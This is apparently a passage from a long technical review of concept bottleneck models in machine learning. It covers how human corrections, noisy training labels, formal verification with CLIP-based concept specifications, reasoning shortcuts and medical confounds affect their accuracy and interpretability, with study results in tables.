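An intervention changes only the input to the label predictor. If arthritis often comes with swelling, a model can use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction, but this doesn't show that reducing a patient's swelling would treat the arthritis.

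Corrections were more awkward for the bird photographs, because the label predictor took scores with no fixed upper or lower limit. Koh and colleagues replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data, and a "no" with the 5th. They corrected related attributes together, since a person can give a wing's color in one answer, and they skipped attributes that the photograph didn't show. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. The oracle picked the groups at random, so many of its answers were probably irrelevant to the bird.

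Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike. The problem is somewhat worse than that, because their concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so an oracle that supplies all of them in effect supplies the species.

The best training method depends on how many corrections a model will receive. When Koh and colleagues trained the knee label predictor on human annotations, it had the lowest error of their models once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts, but did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. It had learned from true values, like those the oracle provides, while the other label predictors had learned from the model's own imperfect scores.

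When Koh and colleagues predicted the knee grade with a weighted sum instead of a small neural network, corrections were less effective, although accuracy before the corrections was similar. They could not explain this. The result is inconvenient because a weighted sum is the easiest rule for a person to read.

### Adding a phrase to a caption

Cagliyan and colleagues tested a similar edit on CaBM, which predicts labels from captions. For each of three datasets, they took the test images from the 20 classes that CaBM got wrong most often. They added one phrase to each caption and reran the same text classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

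| Dataset | Original captions | One phrase added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6 | 72.8 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3 | 75.2 | 13.0 |
| Birds | 41.7 | 55.5 | 13.8 |

The added phrase was the top-ranked concept of the image's true class, so the editor already had the right answer. The ranking also favors phrases known to sway this classifier. The test therefore shows that the text influences the label, but not that a user who can't identify the bird could work out which phrase to add.

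Even though the edits relied on knowing the right class, 44.5% of the bird photographs still got the wrong label. A useful comparison would be to add the top phrase of a wrong class to captions that CaBM classifies correctly. If this lowered accuracy about as much as the original edits raised it, the classifier would be about as easy to mislead as to correct.

### When a correct edit gives a wrong label

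A label predictor can misread a true value if it learned from scores that leak information about the label. Suppose that a model separates crows from ravens by its score for "black wings", although both have them. It scores crows at about 0.90 and ravens at about 0.94, and the raven's lead is

100 × (black wings − 0.92)

In one photograph of a crow, glare on the wings lowers the score to 0.5. Raven's lead over crow is −42, so the label is still correct. A birdwatcher notices the low score and corrects it to 1, which raises the lead to 8 and changes the label to raven. The correction was accurate, but it caused an error because the label predictor had learned to use the score as a code for the species.

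Koh and colleagues saw a similar failure on the knee x-rays. They trained one model with very little weight on getting the concepts right (*λ* = 0.01), and its error went up slightly when the oracle replaced its concept values with the true ones.

Wrong concept labels in the training data can also spoil corrections. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the yes-or-no concept labels for the birds, trained models on the altered data, and corrected the models' concepts on test photographs. The table gives the percentage of species the models named correctly.

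| Training labels flipped | No corrections | 10 random corrections | 10 corrections, most uncertain first | Every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 76.8 | 87.0 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 62.1 | 82.0 | 95.7 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 53.1 |

When 40% of the training labels are flipped, a model with every concept corrected is still less accurate than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels. The bad labels damage the rule that predicts the class from the concepts, as well as the concept scores. For Le Conte's sparrow, a small North American bird, "grey back" was among the most important concepts after clean training but had almost no weight after training with 40% noise, so correcting that concept has little effect on the prediction.

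Flipping 40% of the labels at random is extreme, and real annotation errors are rarely random. Random errors did much less harm in Schmalwasser and colleagues' test with simple drawings, but bird attributes are harder to learn. With 20% of the bird labels flipped, accuracy fell to 66% on roughly the most sensitive quarter of the concepts and stayed at 99% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all among the sensitive ones.

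In the table, ten corrections after clean training added 12.7 points when they started with the most uncertain concepts, compared with 2.5 when they were chosen at random. A concept is most uncertain when its predicted probability is near one half, so a program can find these concepts without knowing the right answers. An interface could therefore show a user a few uncertain concepts instead of all 112. This approach would miss confident errors, such as a score near zero or one that tracks the wrong feature.

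Park and colleagues also made wrong corrections on purpose. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few of these, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more, so a user's mistakes did the most harm in the models that most needed correction.

### Corrections to noisy photographs

Corrections should be especially useful when an image is too noisy for the model but still clear enough for an expert. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) by adding random specks to up to 10% of the pixels in each test photograph. Two of their models were bottlenecks added to an already trained network, one strict and one with a side channel. The table gives their accuracy on birds, in percent.

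| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 69.0 | 3.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 71.8 | 4.3 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

In the strict bottleneck, correcting every concept gives the label predictor the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy, so accuracy is nearly the same on both. The other model's side channel still carries features from the noisy photograph, which distort the label even after every concept is corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. The model with the side channel is 4.6 points more accurate on clean photographs, which is within the variation between training runs, but 33.5 points less accurate on noisy ones.

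The strict model's recovery is less impressive than it looks, because once a person has supplied every concept, the image no longer affects the label and the person has done all the recognition. Supplying every concept also means answering 112 questions about a bird, which few experts would do to identify it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model, MixCEM, that reduces the side channel when the image looks unfamiliar. It represents each concept by a fixed vector, the same for all images, plus a vector computed from the image:

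concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − *H*(*p*)) × image vector

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the concept applies, and *H*(*p*) is its entropy in bits, which is highest when the model is least certain. The image vector keeps 71% of its size at *p* = 0.95 and 3% at *p* = 0.6. Noise tends to make the concept predictions less certain, so the formula shrinks the image vector when it is most likely to do harm.

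With only a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM's accuracy on noisy animal photographs after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of an ordinary concept embedding model, whose concept vectors all depend on the image. With incomplete concept lists, it didn't always recover the accuracy it had on clean images. The method also relies on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images, but a different scanner or background could make it confidently wrong, which would leave the side channel open.

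### What people do with the controls

Bogani and colleagues ran two online studies with native English speakers from the UK. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

Each participant received either no support, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could switch on and off to see whether the label changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model labelled eight of the ten correctly. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

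| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

A participant who copied the model's label every time would have scored 80%. The groups that saw concepts scored only 2 or 3 points higher.

On emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy, and they did not differ significantly overall. But seeing the concepts helped people reject bad advice. When the model was wrong, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. On sparrows, both groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people without support, while the label-only group was not. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group.

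Participants were more likely to edit concepts that the model had wrong than those it had right. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Most of the wrong concepts therefore stayed wrong, whereas Koh and colleagues' oracle corrects every one.

Even small rates of mistaken edits matter because the model usually gets most concepts right. If it gets one of the six concepts wrong, then at these rates participants would correct an average of 0.33 concepts per sparrow and introduce 0.25 errors (5 × 0.05). On emails they would correct 0.22 and introduce 0.45. That may be one reason editing didn't help with emails, where participants were right 82% of the time when they edited and 83% when they didn't. Some of the email edits counted as errors may be reasonable, though, since people can disagree about whether an email conveys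 time pressure.

On sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they didn't. In both studies, about a third of the people who could edit never did. Leaving them out raises the editing group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than the label-only group's, but only just (*p* = 0.049).

This is the study's best evidence for editing, but it isn't a randomized comparison. People who choose to edit may also look more carefully at the birds. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the non-editors made no such difference on emails, so diligence is unlikely to explain the whole difference on birds. They may be right, but diligence may also help more when the evidence is a visible stripe than when it is the tone of an email.

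Editing had mixed effects on people's confidence in their decisions and their views of the model. On sparrows, the group that could edit concepts was more confident than the group without support (median 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the supported groups. In both studies, people who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a human novice. That could be a healthy response to seeing a model's mistakes.

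Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to see and the users are willing to edit. The advice is sensible, but the two studies differed in both how familiar the task was and how clear the concepts were, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Conditions in the sparrow study were also favorable, because the researchers used only photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked those annotations by hand. They also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the group without support.

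Six concepts and two possible answers are far fewer than a birdwatcher would face with 200 species. With more species, help might be more valuable, but people would also have more concepts to check. Bogani and colleagues cite an earlier blackjack experiment by Furby and colleagues, with 13 people per group. It found some benefit from editing, particularly when the model was fairly inaccurate.

### Editing movement

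CoMo, a 2024 system from Yatskar's group, applies the idea to animation. It generates 3D human movement from a written description and uses *pose codes* in place of concept scores. Each code represents a measurable attribute of a pose, such as how far a knee is bent. *Making Pose Representations More Expressive and Disentangled via Residual Vector Quantization* (2025) explains that CoMo combines codes to build each pose, so users can edit a movement by changing some of them.

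Some of the difficulties with classifiers are milder here. An animator knows what movement they want and can see whether an edit has produced it, so they don't need to look up the right answer. The edit still has to do what the code's name suggests and leave the rest of the movement unchanged.

Pose codes also leave things out, as lists of concepts do. Jeong and Choi (2025), in *Pose-Guided Residual Refinement for Interpretable Text-to-Motion Generation and Editing*, say that CoMo describes movement frame by frame and so loses subtle timing and fine detail, which often makes local edits less precise. Their system adds a second set of codes, without names, to carry the missing detail. These codes are much like a side channel, and an edit to a named code could fail if the unnamed ones already determined the movement. Jeong and Choi therefore randomly drop unnamed codes during training so that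 the system doesn't depend on them too heavily.

*LaMoGen* (2026), a later system, lets users revise a movement through conversation with a language model. On a standard test of how well movements fit their original descriptions, the correct description was among the three best matches for 79.6% of LaMoGen's generated movements and 79.0% of CoMo's. The paper demonstrates the editing itself with visual examples, which show that edits can work but not how often they do what the user asked.

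## What can be verified about a model that works through words?

People use "verification" for three kinds of check. A person can check that a stated reason is true of the image, such as that the bird in a photograph has a red beak, or that the model's rule matches expert knowledge, such as that a red beak should count toward "cardinal". A program can also prove that a property holds for every input in some set. Proof is the strictest check, but existing proofs for image classifiers that use written concepts cover only small sets of inputs. Like the algebra on the cardinal's weights, these proofs are also about concept scores rather than what the photographs show.

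### Writing a specification in words

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that standard tools for proving facts about neural networks work with properties stated in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. An image classifier's inputs are pixels. One can specify that a tiny change to the pixels must not change the label, but nobody knows how to write a formula over pixels that means "has wheels".

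Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP to give such phrases a meaning. Their specification language has two basic statements. One says that the classifier gives an image a certain label, and the other says that one concept scores higher than another for that image. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

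predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

means that any image the classifier labels "truck" must score higher on "wheels" than on "ears". Each score is the cosine between CLIP's embedding of the image and the average embedding of many captions that mention the concept.

Comparing the CLIP scores of two concepts avoids having to decide how high a score must be before an image counts as showing wheels. But it makes the specification weak, since an image with no wheels satisfies it if "ears" scores lower than "wheels".

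The classifier in this work is an ordinary network, not a concept bottleneck. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that meets the specification as predicting "truck" for the right reasons, but the formula requires only that the label never occur without the higher wheels score. A classifier could meet that requirement even if the label didn't depend on wheels. In a strict bottleneck, a proof could establish what the label depends on, because the label predictor receives only the concept scores.

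### Why the last layers are enough

A proof that started from pixels would have to cover both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder, which is far too much computation. Mangal and colleagues avoid this with the linear map from *Text2Concept*. They split the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector *h*, and a head, which turns *h* into a label. They then fit a table of weights *M* and a list of constants *d* so that

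*z* = *Mh* + *d*

is as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image, and they compute the concept scores from *z*.

Both the label and the concept scores now depend on the image only through *h*. By their theorem, a specification holds for every image in a set *B* exactly when it holds for every feature vector that the encoder produces from *B*. This is because two images with the same *h* get the same label and the same scores, so every basic statement, and every combination of basic statements, has the same truth value for both. The prover can therefore work with the head alone.

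The remaining problem is also linear. Write *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the "wheels" and "ears" embeddings, scaled to length 1. Both cosines divide by the length of *z*, so that length cancels, and "wheels > ears" becomes

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) · (*Mh* + *d*) > 0

The head is a single linear layer, so "truck scores higher than every other class" is a set of linear inequalities too. A solver searches for an *h* that is labeled "truck" but violates "wheels > ears". If none exists, the specification is proved. Each check took at most a few seconds.

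Suppose that *h* has only two entries, each between 0 and 1, that the classifier scores "truck" above "cat" when *h*₁ > *h*₂, and that "wheels" outscores "ears" when *h*₁ > 2*h*₂. The vector (0.6, 0.5) is then a counterexample, because it gets the label "truck" but "wheels" does not outscore "ears", since 0.6 is less than 2 × 0.5 = 1. But if *h*₁ is at least 0.5 and *h*₂ is at most 0.2, then 2*h*₂ is at most 0.4, so "wheels" always outscores "ears" and the specification holds throughout that region.

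Mangal and colleagues call the two embedding spaces *faithfully aligned* if the classifier's mapped features, *Mh* + *d*, equal CLIP's own embedding for every image. A proof about the mapped scores would then also be a proof about CLIP's scores. In their experiment the alignment was only approximate, and the map explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings of test images. CLIP correctly labeled one photograph "plane", but the classifier's mapped features gave "ship", the same wrong label the classifier itself gave.

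The theorem holds without faithful alignment, but then a proof covers only the mapped scores. This may be an advantage for studying the classifier, since the mapped scores reflect what its encoder extracted from the image, including any mistakes. Mangal and colleagues therefore test whether the mapped scores are sensible on real photographs.

### What the solver found

The classifier was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, cars and frogs, with 96.7% accuracy. Annotators had marked which of 18 attributes appeared in each photograph. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of that class's training images. Pairing each class's relevant attributes with its irrelevant ones gave 522 comparisons, 72 for trucks. On test photographs of trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving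 "text". For the proofs, the researchers kept only comparisons that held on over 95% of the training images.

Mangal and colleagues also needed a set of inputs. Nobody knows how to describe the set of all realistic photographs mathematically, so they used boxes, which give each entry of *h* a lowest and a highest value. The largest box for trucks spans the features of every image that the classifier labeled "truck". A smaller one spans only the correctly labeled images. A third method groups images with similar patterns of features, and it gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. The violations were smaller in the smaller boxes, and Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Every specification held in three boxes, but each of these contained a single feature vector, so the proof covered little more than a test on one image would.

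They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes centered on the average embedding of each class. The solver found a counterexample to every specification they tried, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average in each direction.

These counterexamples don't necessarily reveal faults. A box with 512 dimensions contains many combinations of values that no photograph produces, and the vector that breaks the rule may be one of them. Successful proofs are rare, but each one holds for every image whose features fall inside the box.

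### From proofs to searches and alarms

Later work mostly uses such specifications for testing. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, records which concept comparisons hold for each photograph. It compares a new photograph's pattern with the typical patterns for correctly and incorrectly labeled images, and flags the photograph if its pattern is more like those of the incorrectly labeled ones. This method detected wrong labels with about 80% accuracy.

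The method may not be accurate enough to serve as an alarm for wrong labels. If it were right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect labels, and the classifier were 96.7% accurate, then in 1,000 photographs it would flag about 26 of the 33 mistakes and about 193 correct labels.

Hu and colleagues also use the map to locate faults. If CLIP's text embeddings assign the right class to the mapped features but the classifier doesn't, the fault is probably in the head. By this test, about 60% of ordinary mistakes came from the head. But about 90% of the mistakes caused by adversarial changes, tiny alterations designed to fool a network, came from the encoder, which Mangal and colleagues' proofs leave out.

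In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for small changes to an image that make a model break a rule such as "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign". Any counterexample would be an actual image rather than a point in a box. They argue that CLIP's text embeddings can confuse similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon", so they would detect concepts with linear probes trained on labeled examples and attached to whichever layer suits the concept. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and a search that finds no violation doesn't prove there is none.

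### Right labels, obeyed rules, wrong concepts

Even a proof covering every possible image would only establish facts about the model's scores, not what its concepts mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a failure called a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a model gives the right labels and obeys its rule although its concepts mean the wrong things. This failure affects models that learn their concepts only from the labels, using a rule that people have written in advance.

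The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the model has swapped the two concepts, so its "red light" score responds to pedestrians and its "pedestrian" score to red lights. Someone then installs the model in an ambulance, with a new emergency rule that lets it pass red lights but not pedestrians.

| On the road | Model's concepts | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
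|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go (right) | go (right) |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop (right) | stop (wrong) |
| Both | both | stop (right) | stop (right) |

Under the emergency rule, a program can prove that the ambulance never drives on when the pedestrian concept is active. The proof is correct, but the ambulance still drives at pedestrians when the concept fails to activate.

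More training data would not have prevented this. The ordinary rule treats the two concepts identically, so the model that swaps them still gets every combination right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. For instance, if a model learns only that two digits add up to 3, it can read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. Other shortcuts merge concepts instead of swapping them. In an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a network reads every pair of digits that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2.

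*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can also satisfy "if P, then Q" by never outputting P. For example, a car that never detects pedestrians satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". Likewise, the truck specification holds in any region where the classifier never answers "truck". A proof should therefore come with a count of how often the specification's condition applies.

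*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) measured how inaccurate a model's concepts can be while its labels stay correct. The table shows results for a model that had the correct rule but no concept labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which equals 1 when every prediction is right.

| Task | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
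|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Say whether the sum of two digits is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Classify scenes of two to four simple objects by a logical rule | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The model learned to read the digits in the addition task, which provably has no shortcuts. If it only has to tell whether the sum is odd, it only needs to know whether each digit is odd, so it can treat 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the same digit and still answer correctly.

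Concept bottlenecks usually learn from human annotations or CLIP's scores as well as from labels, so a complete swap is unlikely, but partial failures are common. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP often scores images without a concept above images of the same class that show it, with failure rates of 40 to 50%.

Marconato and colleagues find that direct concept labels are an effective remedy but are expensive to collect. A cheaper method, BEARS, only flags concepts that may be unreliable. It trains several versions of the concept detector, often five to ten, and encourages them to disagree about the concepts while still getting the final labels right. In the driving example, the versions would agree about green lights but not about pedestrians and red lights, so their averaged scores for those two would be uncertain. A person would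 then know which concept names to check first.

### Checking the rule

A model can recognize the right concepts and still learn the wrong rule for combining them. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, but left out all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Even with labels for every digit in the training images, the model reached an F1 of only 0.40 on the missing pairs. When they also trained the label predictor on the correct answers for the true digits, the F1 rose to 0.97.

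One wrong rule that fits all the training pairs is to write 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtract the second number from the first. This correctly gives 0 when both digits are odd or both are even, and 1 for odd-even pairs, but it gives −1 for the missing even-odd pairs. Anyone who knows arithmetic could reject the rule by reading it, without any test images. This is an advantage of a readable label predictor, because test images that would expose the mistake may not exist.

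Readers need something to compare the rule with, so KnoBo, the medical model from Yatskar's group, links its concepts to source documents. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a vision-language model writes a radiology report with a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. GPT-5.2 turns clinical guidelines into logical rules, and clinicians correct them. The Z3 solver then checks whether each diagnosis follows from the findings under those rules.

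The method deliberately does not guarantee that the findings match the image. If the findings mention fluid that isn't in the x-ray, a diagnosis based on that fluid can still pass, so someone has to compare the findings with the x-ray.

### Grounding a concept in example pictures

Checking concepts one image at a time is slow and reveals little about the next image. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) lets people check a concept's meaning once for the whole model. The model learns *prototypes*, small pictures such as a patch of brown hair or a handwritten 3, each with a list of concepts. It cuts a new image into parts, matches each part to the most similar prototype, and gives the part that prototype's concepts. A label predictor then uses only these yes-or-no concepts.

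The prototypes and their concepts form a table that a person can read. If only two prototypes carry the concept "red", then

red is active ⇔ some part looks like picture 1 or picture 2

A picture of a green object in the "red" list would show that the concept is misaligned. To keep each picture faithful to its prototype, the model recomputes the prototype's vector from the picture, so the vector can't hold information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, it also replaces every prototype with the closest real image part from the training data.

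This lowers accuracy only slightly compared with an ordinary concept bottleneck. The prototype model named 63.4% of bird species correctly, against 63.6% for the bottleneck and 64.5% for a black-box network. On celebrity faces, the figures were 83.0%, 84.0% and 84.7%. The table also makes repairs possible. When the model had been trained on digits with some wrong concept labels, correcting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

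A neural network measures how much a new image "looks like" a prototype, so a person can verify what the prototypes show but not why the image matched one of them. For birds, the model treats the whole photograph as a single part. A reader can confirm that a prototype has black wings, but a new bird might match it because of its head or the branch it sits on. Cutting the image into parts reduces this uncertainty, because the model hides everything outside a part when it scores that part. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also ties each concept to a location in medical images and reports accuracy comparable to standard bottlenecks.

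Adding prototypes, like adding concepts to a list, makes the model more accurate but gives people more to check. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models* uses example rows from the tables to support its claim that people can recognize the concepts. A measurement of how often people catch a wrong prototype would be stronger evidence.

### Checking a written explanation

A person can check free-text statements against an image only if they can see it, which blind people who ask a vision-language model about a photograph cannot do. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) scores the model's explanations for these users. In one example, the model incorrectly identifies the time in a photograph as noon, and its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak.

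The first score, *visual fidelity*, measures how well the image supports the explanation. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details and answers them using the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for the noon explanation.

The second score, *contrastiveness*, measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. A program hides the answer words in the explanation, and a language model estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each option. For the photograph, the estimates were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, and almost nothing for the rest, so

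contrastiveness = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57

The explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows, so it supports "afternoon" nearly as well.

In a user study, participants judged whether a model's answers were correct without seeing the images. Showing them the product of the two scores along with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

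The scores may help least with the questions blind people ask about their own photographs, where they need the scores most. On a test of common-sense questions about images, the product of the scores was on average 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On blind people's questions, the difference was only 0.06, though it was 0.10 for visual fidelity alone. One likely reason is that these questions come without a list of possible answers, so a language model has to generate the alternatives used to measure contrastiveness.

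A high score also doesn't show that the answer depended on the explanation. In most of the experiments, the model gave its answer first and explained it afterwards. GPT-4o, which checks the details, is also a network that can misread an image.

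## Do written concepts help when the test data differ from the training data?

A medical model built on written concepts was far more accurate than ordinary networks when its training images contained a misleading pattern and its test images reversed it. On chest x-rays with the pattern reversed, it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a fine-tuned network. But a black-box model trained on the same concept data reached 55.1%. On images from other hospitals or laboratories, with no planted pattern, the benefits have been smaller and less consistent.

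### When the label goes with the patient's sex

Suppose a collection of chest x-rays shows two conditions: atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, and effusion, in which fluid gathers around the lung. In the training images, every patient with atelectasis is a man and every patient with effusion is a woman. Sex is then a *confound*, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not evidence for it. A network can get every training label right by distinguishing men from women.

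Test images drawn in the same way, called *in-domain*, won't reveal this. A tester has to use *out-of-domain* images, which come from different conditions. Here that means reversing the link, so that the men have effusion and the women atelectasis. If the two labels are equally common, three simple rules would have these accuracies:

| Rule | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Go by sex alone | 100% | 0% |
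| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| Go by the lungs, with 20% errors | 80% | 80% |

An out-of-domain accuracy well below 50% therefore means that a model is mostly following the confound.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built a test of this kind with 3,000 training x-rays. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a standard type of large image network, and it got 97.0% right in-domain and 30.9% out-of-domain. Of their nine other such tests, four use x-rays, and the confound is the patient's age, position or race, or the collection the image came from. The other five use skin lesion images labeled benign or malignant, and the confound is sex, age, body site, skin color or hospital.

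Confounds also occur naturally in hospital data. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases, including a hip-fracture classifier whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, close to chance, once researchers matched the patients on personal characteristics and hospital procedures. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that newer models that accept both images and text also rely on shortcuts in medical images.

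### How KnoBo works

Yang and colleagues argue that vision networks lack a suitable *prior* for medical images, meaning built-in assumptions that guide learning when the data mislead. As evidence, they compared linear classifiers trained on raw pixels with ones trained on the features of networks with random weights. On everyday photographs, a random vision transformer's features gave 30.7% accuracy and raw pixels gave 16.0%. On x-rays, raw pixels were slightly better (53.2% against 50.6%), and on skin lesions the two did equally well. This is weak evidence about the networks they later compared with KnoBo, because those networks, one of which KnoBo uses as its encoder, had already been trained on medical images.

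KnoBo supplies the prior in words. Its training has three stages:

1. A search program looks up the names of the conditions in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. GPT-4 reads the best matches and writes yes-or-no questions about visible signs, such as "Is there lung collapse?", without using the name of the condition. Each new question becomes another search. KnoBo keeps the 150 questions that its concept classifiers answer most accurately.
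2. For each question, a language model reads 2,000 reports that doctors wrote about x-rays in a separate collection, and decides whether each report implies "yes". A small classifier then learns to predict these answers from the encoder's features of the x-rays.
3. A linear layer learns to predict the condition from the 150 concept scores. Only this stage uses the confounded training images.

In the third stage, a penalty keeps the weights in line with medical knowledge. For each pair of label and concept, a language model chooses a sign *s*, which is +1 if the concept should count for the label and −1 if it should count against it. With *N* labels, *k* concepts and a weight *w* for each pair, training minimizes

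label error + (1 ÷ *Nk*) × Σ |tanh(*w*) − *s*|

where the sum runs over all pairs and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If *s* is +1, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1, and a weight of −2 adds 1.96.

Suppose women in the confounded images, who all have effusion, score slightly higher on "Are the lung volumes low?" Training on the labels alone would then push that concept's weight toward effusion. If the language model marked low lung volumes as counting against effusion, the penalty discourages such a weight. However, the penalty has no setting for an irrelevant concept. A weight of 0 is always penalized, so training pushes every concept to count for or against every label.

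### Accuracy with the confound reversed

The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" refers to ten other datasets, five for each kind of image, that Yang and colleagues split at random or used without adding a confound. The black box with concept data is a fine-tuned encoder with a linear probe.

| Model | X-rays: in-domain | X-rays: out-of-domain | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: in-domain | Skin: out-of-domain | Skin: ordinary |
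|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Black box with concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

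(KnoBo's five out-of-domain results on skin actually average 71.9%. The published 70.5% is the average without the hospital test.)

KnoBo has the highest out-of-domain accuracy on both x-rays and skin lesions. On ordinary data, it is behind the best black box by 0.7 points on x-rays and 6.2 points on skin lesions. The x-ray figure is an average over five datasets. KnoBo is the most accurate model on two of them but is 8.5 points behind the vision transformer on one that includes COVID-19. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger deficit on skin lesions to poorer training data for the concepts. They had no doctors' reports for skin lesions, so they used a version of GPT-4 that accepts images to write the descriptions.

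KnoBo reduces the effect of confounds such as age, sex and race, but Yatskar's claim that it can "accurately avoid" them is too strong. With the age confound reversed, KnoBo classified 38.8% of the x-rays correctly, which is much better than the vision transformer's 3.2% but below the 50% expected from guessing.

Whether KnoBo is the better choice depends on how often the misleading link holds where someone uses the model. If a share *q* of patients fit the training pattern, a model's accuracy is

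*q* × in-domain accuracy + (1 − *q*) × out-of-domain accuracy

With the x-ray averages, KnoBo is more accurate than the vision transformer whenever *q* is below about 86%. For skin lesions, the threshold is about 70%. If the confound is unrelated to the label in the new hospital, *q* is 50%, and KnoBo would classify 74% of x-rays correctly and the vision transformer 57%. These figures apply to models trained on a perfect confound. A weaker link between confound and label in the training data would probably mislead the vision transformer less.

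### What did the work?

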